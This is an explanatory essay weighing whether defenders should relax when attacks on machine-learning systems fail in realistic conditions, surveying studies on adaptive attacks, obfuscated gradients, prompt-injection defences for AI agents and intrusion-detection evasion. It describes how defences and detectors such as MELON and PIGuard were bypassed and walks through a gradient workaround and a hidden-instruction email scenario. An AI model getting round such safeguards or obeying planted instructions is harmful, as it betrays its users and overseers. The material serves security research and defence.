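# When an attack fails in realistic conditions, should defenders relax?

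## What it means for an attack to fail

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, such as image classifiers, spam filters and chatbots, and of ways to defend them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and mid-2024. Many of those papers describe attacks that work, but some researchers report that a known attack stops working once the attacker has to cope with limited access, a small budget, awkward physical conditions or a risk of detection. A failed-attack result is a report that particular attacks did not work under stated conditions. A defender who reads one has to decide whether to worry less, but attackers can read it too and change their method.

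### Attacks, attackers and success rates

Five kinds of attack come up repeatedly. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misreads it, such as a road sign with stickers that make a car's vision system mistake it for a different sign. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer built it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or a document, to divert it from its user's task. In data poisoning, the attacker plants or alters examples in a model's training data. In membership inference, an attack on privacy, the attacker queries a trained model to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in its training data.

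Whether any of these succeeds depends on who is attacking and with what. A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, a claim of robustness is often either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could tamper with the model. The attacker budget includes money, queries, computing time, expert hours and the risk of detection an attacker will accept.

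An attacker has white-box access when they know everything about the model, including its internal parameters, and black-box access when they can do little more than send inputs and see the outputs. Real products can fall in between. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a commercial malware detector. Its general design is public, but its training data and some of the signals it relies on are private.

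The usual rule about what to assume an attacker knows is older than computers. In *La cryptographie militaire*, an article of January 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set six conditions for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not need secrecy, and that the enemy could get hold of it without doing any harm. He meant the tables, code books and devices, which too many people would carry and which might be lost in any engagement. The key could stay secret because correspondents could change it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system", as Petitcolas (2023) recounts in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the model, but should assume that attackers know how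 the defence works.

Kerckhoffs also rejected the view, held by some authorities, that a field cipher need only resist for three or four hours because orders lose their value by then. Some messages stay valuable for longer, such as a report from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. And once the enemy has broken one message, it can read every later message in the same key at once, however much work the first break took.

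Testers can try a defence against a fixed attack suite, a set of attacks they choose in advance and do not change in response to the system under test. Or they can use an adaptive attack, which someone designs or revises with knowledge of the defence or obstacle it must get past. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break twelve defences for language models. They complain that most such defences had been tested only against ready-made attacks or generic ones run on a small computing budget.

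Either way, the result is usually reported as an attack success rate, which is easy to misread. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) defines it as the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards, but notes that definitions vary. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates are shares of goals (such as harmful requests), and that a goal may count as met if just one of many attempts works. If each attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that chance is 98%.

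The figure of 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who credited their own jailbreak method with a success rate of 89% and a rival method with 31%, but drew 392 responses per request for their own method and one for the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues put undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and sampled 50 responses to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An attack that fails 99 times in 100 may therefore be serious if the attacker can try it a few hundred times.

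Grading adds its own error. Studies often use another program to decide whether a response counts as a success. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed exactly half the time on each of two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the grader more often mistakes failures for successes on the first system and successes for failures on the second.

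A rate of zero needs a further check of the test's detection power, which is the probability that the test would have found a weakness if there was one. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion random inputs. A tester who runs a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing any difference.

### Four reasons an attack can fail

In an invented example, a company gives its staff an AI assistant that reads incoming email and can send messages. An attacker sends one employee an email with a hidden instruction telling the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. (Vassilev and colleagues include this kind of email forwarding among the known risks of prompt injection.) The assistant summarises the email and forwards nothing. The attack has failed for one of four reasons, but the company's log looks the same in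 each case.

An attack may fail because the attacker did it badly. The instruction may have been clumsy, or it may work only one time in fifty. In that case the company's system did not stop the attack, and someone more careful or just more persistent may well get through next time. Researchers also run attacks badly. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) catalogues the ways automated attacks break down while searching for a working input, which makes a model look more robust than it is. It introduces six indicators to detect these failures and tests them on more than 15 models. According to Carlini and colleagues, off-the-shelf attack settings are a common cause, because other researchers tuned them against older defences.

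The attack may also have failed because a defence worked. If the company runs a filter that strips out text a human reader could not see, the same email will fail every time for as long as the filter stays on. A different email might still succeed, depending on whether the filter blocks the whole idea or just this way of hiding it, and the failed attempt does not show which. It can also be hard to tell a good defence from a bad attack. Many automated attacks use the model's gradient, a calculation of which small change to the input would most increase the model's error. Some defences disrupt that calculation, so the attack fails. But the inputs that fool the model still exist, and Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about the defence can find them another way.

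Now suppose there is no filter, but the mail system shortens long messages before the assistant sees them, to save on computing costs, and happened to cut out the instruction. The length limit is a realistic obstacle, meaning a condition of real use that hinders an attack, whether or not anyone put it there as a defence. The attack will keep failing in long emails, perhaps for years, until an attacker moves the instruction to the top of the message or the company raises the limit because staff complain about poor summaries. Since nobody thinks of the limit as security, nobody will ask whether raising it is safe.

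Physical attacks face many such obstacles, which were at issue in a 2017 dispute over whether doctored stop signs could fool a moving car. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that objects made to mislead a vision model tend to work in some frames of a video but not others, and proposed watching for this inconsistency as a sign of an attack in progress.

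The last possibility is that the attacker lacked access or money. This one had never used the assistant, could not rehearse, and sent only one email for fear of alerting the company. The failure then reflects the attacker's limits and is very weak evidence about the system. A former employee who knows how the assistant behaves, or a group that can buy the same product and practise on it, may find the attack easier. Suciu and colleagues built a scheme that describes such limits by what the attacker knows about the signals, learning algorithm and training examples, and by which parts of the input the attacker can change. When they restricted attackers along these lines, an evasion attack from earlier research became less effective. They warn that tests which overestimate the attacker give a false picture of the danger. Vassilev and colleagues warn of the opposite error, that evaluations may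 miss weaknesses open to people with "more time, resourcing, or luck".

One failed email isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but an experimenter can start to do so by removing possible causes one at a time. If the same email still fails with the filter off, the failure didn't depend on the filter. If it succeeds once the assistant sees the full message, the length limit was stopping it. Giving the tester an account and a week to practise shows how much the failure depended on limited access. But several causes may each be enough to stop the email, in which case removing only one changes nothing.

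### What it would mean to relax

A defender can relax by ranking a threat lower, spending less on it, or removing a defence, and each calls for a different amount of evidence. If the company ranks hidden instructions in email below stolen passwords, that decision is easy to reverse. Spending less is harder to undo, because the people who understood the threat move to other work. Removing a defence is the riskiest, because it changes the conditions under which the attack failed. If the hidden instruction failed while the filter was running, that result doesn't justify switching the filter off.

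Even a detector that a skilled attacker can beat may be worth keeping. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tried, but they grant that detectors block some unsophisticated attacks. Defenders can also rank one threat lower without relaxing overall. Evtimov and colleagues judged that the most-studied adversarial examples, which rely on tiny changes to an image's pixels, are not a significant concern for deployed systems. But they thought cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop.

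Researchers hold roughly three views of what a failed attack shows. The first is that a failure means little unless the attacker was adaptive, meaning that they knew about the obstacle and tried hard to get round it. The second is that realistic obstacles are evidence of safety, because real attackers face conditions that laboratory studies often assume away. The third is that attackers adapt only when it is profitable, so an obstacle protects a system as long as getting past it costs more than the attack would bring in.

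People can hold parts of more than one of these views, and much of their disagreement is factual. Failures under realistic conditions deserve real weight if the obstacles that stop one attack usually stop a redesigned version too, but little if a modest redesign usually gets through. It also matters how hard the attackers tried. Evtimov and colleagues report that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt even with thorough knowledge of the system, so a single failure is weak evidence on any view. Finally, it matters whether criminals and other attackers outside the laboratory change their methods when blocked or find an easier target.

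The cost of adapting an attack also matters, particularly if AI can now do part of the work. Nasr and colleagues deliberately left cost out: they gave their attackers ample computing power and tested whether each defence could hold, not how expensive it was to break. Their results therefore cannot show whether an attacker who has to make a profit would have bothered. Such an attacker probably would if the first break were cheap. Kerckhoffs's point about the reused key suggests that even an expensive first break might not deter an attacker who can use the same method on the next company.

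## The view that only adaptive attackers count

Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye, Florian Tramèr, Milad Nasr and their co-authors have spent years breaking defences that had passed their designers' own tests. They conclude that when a fixed suite of attacks fails, the tester has mostly learned that the defence stops those particular attacks. An attacker who notices this will try different ones.

Their argument depends on the defender committing first, by publishing a method or shipping a product, and the attacker then choosing an attack knowing the defence. If s(a, d) is the success rate of attack a against defence d, and the attacker can pick any attack in a set A, the defender needs to know the largest value of s(a, d) over A. A fixed suite covers only a small part of A, so the highest success rate in the suite is at most that maximum and may be lower.

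The shortfall is likely to be large, because designers usually know the standard attacks and build their defences around them. Nasr and colleagues call this overfitting, where a model does well on examples like its training data and badly on others. An overfitted model can still be useful in most of machine learning, because many of its inputs will resemble that data, but attackers look for inputs that don't.

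This group counts a failed attack in a defence's favour, though not as proof, when capable people who understand the defence have tried as hard as they can to break it.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

An early test of the argument concerned detectors, which inspect an image and reject it if it looks like an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. When the attacker had full knowledge of each detector, five of the ten added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

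One of these detectors was an image classifier with an extra category for adversarial examples. On pictures of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack program against the complete system, including the extra category, and it succeeded every time, though the changes to each picture had to be about 10% larger on average. A tester who stopped after the first experiment would have reported that the detector was nearly perfect.

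A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified a common reason why defences look stronger than they are. Most attacks on image classifiers work in small steps, following the gradient to make each pixel slightly lighter or darker while keeping the total change too small for a person to notice. Athalye and colleagues say a defence has obfuscated gradients when its design leaves the attacker without a usable gradient, intentionally or not.

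Thermometer encoding, one of the defences they studied, shows how this happens. It turns a pixel's brightness, a number between 0 and 1, into a row of bits. With ten bits, the first is 1 if the brightness is above 0.1, the second is 1 if it is above 0.2, and so on, so a brightness of 0.68 becomes 1111110000.

Suppose a model looks at a single pixel. It counts the ones, doubles the count and subtracts 13, then answers "cat" if the result is negative and "dog" if positive. A brightness of 0.68 gives six ones, a score of −1 and the answer "cat". The attacker may change the brightness by at most 0.031, a limit Athalye and colleagues used in many of their tests. That is enough to fool the model, because raising the brightness to 0.71 switches on the seventh bit, which raises the score to +1 and changes the answer to "dog".

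But the gradient doesn't lead the attacker there. The score rises in steps as brightness increases, and 0.68 is on the flat part of a step. A tiny nudge in either direction leaves all ten bits unchanged, so the score stays at −1 and the gradient is exactly zero. With no direction to move in, the program stays where it is and reports failure, although the wrong answer is only 0.03 away.

Athalye and colleagues get round this by using the real encoding to compute the model's output and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. In the example, the number of ones is roughly ten times the brightness, so the attacker can replace the staircase with a straight ramp of slope 10. The model doubles the count, so the slope of the score is 20. This is only an approximation, but it gives the attacker the right direction, which is to make the pixel brighter. The attacker raises the brightness by 0.01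 at a time and checks the real model after each step. The output is still "cat" at 0.69 and 0.70, and it changes to "dog" at 0.71.

The same substitution worked on real images. Thermometer encoding's designers had tested it with their own attack, which left the model 50% accurate. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to zero. The designers had also reported 80% accuracy under attack when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, which trains a model to classify attacked images correctly. With the smooth substitute, accuracy fell to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

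The designers' own results had included a clue, because the 80% model's accuracy dropped to 67% when they attacked it with images made to fool a different model. An attacker with full access can do everything an attacker with less access can, so full access should never produce a weaker attack. When it does, the full-access attack is probably malfunctioning.

Randomness can also hide the gradient. One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. Its designers called an attack covering a wider range of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices at each step, and the defence's accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

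Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference in 2018. Their designers claimed, without a mathematical guarantee, that the defences could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not push their accuracy below what their designers had claimed, although for one of them that was only about 16%.

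Designers responded by testing against adaptive attacks themselves. Almost none had done so in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then attacked thirteen recent defences, nearly all of which had passed such a test, and defeated every one. One classifier's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%, and a detector reported to catch 71.4% of attacks caught none.

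So it isn't enough for a tester to call an attack adaptive. Many designers had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and run it unchanged against their own. Others gave the attack program a badly chosen goal, which it could meet without fooling the model. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences. They concluded that people have to tailor the attack to each defence by hand.

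Some of the breaks were partial. In one case the researchers thought the designers "seemed to have done everything right", and expected the defence to survive. They found a better goal for the attack and cut the accuracy of one version from 55% to 37%, but no further. They thought 37% was close to the true figure because the defence was simple, it showed no sign of hiding its gradient, and running the attack for longer and from more starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. These reasons made their conclusion much more convincing than a bare report that an attack failed.

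### Language models

Failed attacks on language models are harder to interpret than failed attacks on image classifiers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that simple programs reliably found the worst case for image classifiers, and did it better than people. Text is made of separate words, so an attacker can't adjust it by tiny amounts, and "harmful output" is hard to express as a formula that a program could maximise. As of 2025, people were still better than programs at finding inputs that break language models. An automated attack on a language model may therefore fail because the program searched badly.

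Nasr and colleagues took account of this when they tested twelve defences in October 2025. Their work was published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They used four families of attack. The first adapted the gradient method to text. The second used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model tries an input, receives a score and learns what scores well. The third was an evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts and another graded them, for up to 800 queries per test case. The fourth was a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

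The defences fell into four types. Prompting defences add instructions or markers that tell the model which text to obey. Training defences use examples of attacks to teach the model to resist them. Filters are separate programs that screen the text. Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions as before.

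Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an agent (a language model that can use tools such as email) comes across planted instructions. For the seven defences that work with any model, the table gives the share of test cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task, first with AgentDojo's standard fixed attack and then with the evolutionary search.

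| Defence (type) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
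| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (secret knowledge) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is a training defence that comes as its own model. The attack success rate against it rose from 5% to 96%. The other four defences needed different tests. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a prompting defence, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, both training defences. Against Data Sentinel, which relies on secret knowledge, the attackers could redirect the model to a different task about as well as with no defence.

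Against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, the fixed attack never succeeded, while the adaptive one succeeded in three cases out of four. Anyone who added a defence to that model and tested it with the fixed attack would have recorded a perfect score even if the defence did nothing.

Some defences still helped against adaptive attacks. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the attacker's success rate from 75% to just under 50%. But on Gemini, PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

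People eventually beat every challenge in the contest. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both the contestants and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. But most individual submissions failed. In one challenge using Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded with no defence in place and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. Whether MELON's low failure rate or its eventual defeat matters more depends on how many attempts a real attacker gets.

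### Other comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks

Other groups have also found that attacks succeed more often when they are adapted to the target. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, got past all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by the US government's NIST in January 2025, describes tests of agent hijacking, NIST's term for prompt injection that takes control of an agent. An upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks, but the success rate rose sharply when testers developed new attacks for that model. NIST later helped to analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports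 that they hijacked each of the 13 leading models at least once.

Part of the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks may come from the number of attempts rather than from adaptation. Adaptive attackers usually get many attempts, while a fixed attack often gets one. In the US government tests, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a summary by the software company Weights & Biases.

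*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at a 2026 conference, has the same problem. Attacking models succeeded in 0–1% of cases on their first message, and in 8.3–19.0% when they had 15 rounds and could see how the target had responded. Yet an attacker with a 1% chance on each of 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once 14% of the time without learning anything. To separate the effect of adapting from the effect of extra attempts, a tester would have to give the fixed attack as many attempts as the adaptive one.

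*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks than Nasr and colleagues did. It tested seven existing defences on two small open models and recorded the success rate of the strongest attack on each defence. On one model, the average rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On the other, it was 11.5 percentage points higher with adaptive attacks. These figures probably overstate the difference, because the paper tested fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive ones on 40 cases picked for being vulnerable.

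The results for individual defences are more informative. The average success rate against Prompt Sandwiching barely changed between fixed and adaptive attacks, going from 17.1% to 16.3%. Against PIGuard it rose from 3.3% to 33.8%, slightly worse than having no defence. Because PIGuard had the best score of the seven defences under fixed attacks, a buyer who relied on those scores would have chosen the one that did worst under adaptive attacks.

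In one recent test, adaptation made little difference. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a defence in which the model rewrites untrusted text as plain facts before using it, while ordinary code outside the model decides which actions to allow. The rewriting stopped 94% of fixed attacks and 87% of adaptive ones, including those by an attacker with inside knowledge of the defence. This is weak evidence against the idea that defences always collapse, because each type of adaptive attack was tested in only 30 scenarios, which leaves an uncertainty range of 70% to 95%.

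The attacker was also limited to ten queries per scenario. In the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues, the typical successful search took at least 13 queries for every pairing of model and defence, so a limit of about ten would have missed many of their successes. Shkolnikov was also testing his own defence, as the designers of the thirteen defences from 2020 had done. A test by an outside team with a few hundred queries per scenario would be much better.

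### From defences to realistic obstacles

All of this work concerns deliberate defences. Applying it to realistic obstacles, such as a length limit on emails or a camera that sees a sign from a changing angle, requires a further inference. The argument is that adaptive attackers got through defences that experts designed to stop them, so a length limit that nobody designed to stop attacks ought to be easier to beat.

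That inference assumes that a working attack still exists once the obstacle is in place. With obfuscated gradients one does, because the defence only makes the attack harder to find. Other measures leave no working attack to find. Nasr and colleagues left out defences that make an agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was guaranteed to fail against them in most of the study's scenarios. An obstacle can have the same effect by accident. If a company's email assistant cannot send messages, no hidden instruction will make it forward an invoice.

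This view also assumes that attackers can tell when they are getting closer. Tramèr and colleagues had full access to the classifier that fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, and they computed 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or two million in all, to break it. Contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues had much less information and didn't know whether a defence was present, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, then edit their text and try again. Someone who plants an instruction in a stranger's inbox may not see any of the agent's reasoning or actions.

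There is some evidence that attackers can succeed without full knowledge of a defence or full access to it. Carlini and Wagner considered an attacker who knew what kind of detector was in use but had no access to it. The attacker could train a similar detector and develop attacks against that, and they report that these attacks also broke the original detectors. Nasr and colleagues reached 76% success against MELON on one model when their search had no information about how MELON worked, and 95% when it did, so the missing information reduced success, but not by very much. In both cases, though, the attacker could practise, either on a similar detector or on the system itself. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) described it as an open question whether defences that fail against an attacker with full access might still hold against an adaptive attacker with less.

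Finally, extending the argument from defences to obstacles assumes that attackers lose little by trying. Athalye and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, and that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. This is reasonable when an attempt uses only computing time, but less convincing when each failure could get an account closed or bring in the police.

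### Two objections

Critics can reply that anyone setting priorities needs to know how much effort it takes to break each defence, which Nasr and colleagues left out. They had good reason to leave it out, because breaking a sound cipher would take more computation than anyone can muster, and they don't want designers to claim similar security for something a rack of processors can break in a day. The objection still has force, because many decisions about risk concern defences that are neither practically unbreakable nor trivial to break. A defence that takes a skilled team a week to break isn't secure, but it might be enough to deter a petty fraudster. The adaptive results are therefore very good grounds for rejecting a claim that a system is safe, but much weaker grounds for saying that an attack is likely.

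The other objection is that published breaks are a biased sample. Researchers who try to break a defence and fail may never write it up, so the literature could make defences look weaker than they are. The main studies are less open to this objection because of how they chose defences or reported results. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed detectors. Athalye and colleagues took every defence of a defined kind from one conference, and reported the two that held. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, and state that they reported every result. With the twelve from Nasr and colleagues, these studies cover 44 defences, of which 42 did worse than their designers had claimed or than fixed attacks had suggested. A few unpublished failed attacks wouldn't change the overall result much.

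This doesn't address how the attackers and targets were selected. Carlini is an author of all four studies, and he and his co-authors are among the most experienced people in the world at this work. The contest partly answers the worry that only they could succeed, though its participants were volunteers who could win prizes and had nothing to fear from getting caught. The choice of targets is a more serious limitation. All 44 were defences or detection methods from the research literature or from security vendors, and the attackers could nearly always feed their inputs straight into the system. None was an accidental obstacle like the email length limit or required the attacker to make something work in the physical world.

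## The view that realistic obstacles are evidence of safety

Few criminals have as much freedom as the attackers in those studies. Some researchers and security practitioners therefore think that the academic literature overstates the danger. They mostly accept that skilled attackers can break the defences, but doubt that this shows how likely an attack is. They count it as evidence of safety if an attack stops working once the attacker has to guess how the system works or get past the software around it.

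### The rules of the game

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made an early version of this case against their own field, where one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped devise the standard test for image classifiers. They describe an attack as a game whose rules cover what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and who moves first. More than fifty papers on defences used much the same rules, under which the attacker receives an image they did not choose and may alter it only very slightly.

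Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the changes invisible, and found no compelling example. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to get past copyright-detection software, but the viewers will put up with a cropped picture. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works in any light. So if near-invisible changes to a sign fail to fool a moving car, the experiment has ruled out a method that few attackers would have chosen.

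The same reasoning shows that real attackers often have more freedom than the standard rules allow. Gilmer and colleagues took the best available defence for a classifier of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under those rules. When they changed background pixels as much as they liked, leaving the digit easy to read, the defence failed completely. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, and needed a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model. The paper gives defenders good reason to discount one kind of attack, but not to expect attackers to be weak.

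It also matters who moves first. The case for adaptive testing assumes that the defender commits to a design and the attacker responds. In spam filtering, the two sides take turns, and the defender can retrain the filter on examples of the latest trick. A filter that a fully informed attacker could beat may still be useful if the defender can update it faster than spammers change their methods.

### What attackers do to deployed systems

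In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared the research with practice. The team, which included staff from Meta and the security company Norton, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also presented three case studies.

A cybersecurity company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which human experts then had to check. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. When the researchers looked closely at a few of the others, they found simple tricks that phishers have used for decades.

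The second case was Facebook's spam filter, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's response depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer may not know what stopped a message, or even that a model was involved. If four layers each stopped 80% of spam independently, only 0.16% would get through. Real layers aren't fully independent, because one trick may fool several of them. Still, an attack that works on a model in isolation can easily fail against the whole system.

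The third was a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, not on techniques from adversarial machine learning. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which here would have left out the time people spent thinking. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

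Apruzzese and colleagues ask for realistic attackers, not weak ones. They accept that any attack will succeed given enough resources, and that real attackers want more than to fool a model. But they think a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers is worth having, because such attackers are more common.

Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence that real attackers don't compute gradients is weaker than their paper's title suggests. A successful adversarial example may leave no trace of how the attacker made it. The phishing data covered pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector outright. They concede that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)". The case studies do show that simple tricks often work, which gives attackers little reason to try anything harder. That justifies ranking gradient attacks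 below simple ones, but it doesn't show what attackers would do if the simple tricks stopped working.

### How much access attackers have

Researchers can also judge a threat model by asking companies what outsiders can access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 industry AI practitioners. Their companies generally either let people query a model and see its outputs, or gave no access. By comparison, researchers who published attacks assumed that attackers could alter too much of the training data and send too many queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found a similar gap on commercial cloud services. Earlier studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks did worse on these services.

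Grosse and colleagues nevertheless concluded that all six types of attack they considered, including data poisoning, adversarial examples and membership inference, were relevant in practice. Some companies give the necessary access, and some attacks need few queries or little data. The survey covered only access that companies knew they were giving, and a leak or a dishonest employee could provide more.

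Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, complain that reviewers expect defences to be nearly perfect but accept attacks that rest on generous assumptions. They examine a published attack in which a doctor or nurse looks at a patient's records without good reason and makes other requests so that a monitoring model won't notice. The attack assumes that the snooper knows the model's internal workings, which a hospital would normally keep within its IT department.

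The snooper also needs to know what other staff have been looking at. When the snooper had only part of the access log, the success rate fell from 100% to 25% for the covering requests, but only from 77% to 70% for the target record. Even this version of the attack required knowing about nearly 25,000 accesses in a week, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of 140. Someone in the IT department might know enough, but Eykholt and colleagues point out that such a person could bypass the model. The obstacle therefore makes this attack unlikely but doesn't make the records much safer from an insider.

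### An example: network intrusion detection

The argument from access is especially strong for network intrusion detection systems, which monitor an organisation's network traffic and alert staff to possible attacks. Data crosses a network in small units called packets. The system summarises each exchange of packets as a list of numbers, called features, such as its duration and the size of its largest packet. A model then uses these features to classify the traffic as malicious or harmless.

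Most academic attacks on these systems change the list of features directly. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) point out that an outsider normally can't reach that list. An intruder can change only the packets and has to hope that the system turns them into the right feature values. Some features are much easier to influence than others.

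| Feature | Can an intruder change it? |
|---|---|
| Size and timing of the intruder's own packets | Yes, within limits |
| On/off flags in a packet | Only by switching them, which may make the packet invalid |
| Protocol number | Only to another assigned number |
| Destination address | Not without sending the attack somewhere else |
| Size and timing of the replies | Not directly, because the target's computer determines them |

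The features also depend on each other. An intruder can't make an exchange last longer while shortening all the gaps between packets, and making one packet bigger changes the average size as well as the maximum. The altered packets must still arrive and do harm. The receiving computer will discard a packet whose header gives the wrong length, and changing a packet's contents may disable the attack it carries. Images have few such constraints, because an attacker can adjust each pixel separately.

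The intruder also gets little feedback. Many attacks on a hidden model work by querying it repeatedly, but an intrusion detector sends its alerts to the people who run the network. To see them, an outsider would have to break into the detection system. elShehaby and Matrawy ask why anyone with that much control would use gradients when they could simply try different changes and see what worked.

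They first posted this work in 2023. The 2026 version adds a review of attacks published since 2022 and still concludes that evasion is impractical in most real settings. In their experiments, regularly retraining the detector on new data made gradient attacks less effective, even without adversarial examples in that data. They acknowledge that an intruder could still look for indirect signs of how the detector responded, train a substitute model on similar data, or change traffic blindly, which gives inconsistent results.

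This is good evidence of safety against an outsider who knows little about the network. It is weaker against someone who can buy the same product and practise on it, though elShehaby and Matrawy reply that organisations set up the same product differently. The evidence also depends on keeping the choice of features secret. By Kerckhoffs's standard, that choice is a poor secret because several people are likely to know it and the company can't change it as easily as a key.

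Their second paper of 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, relies on failed attacks instead and is less convincing. They ran about 2,200 experiments with three standard gradient attacks and gave the attacker full access to the model and its features. Against a simple model with about 30 features, the attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at the largest change tested. Against larger, adversarially trained models of the same type, the rate was above 50%.

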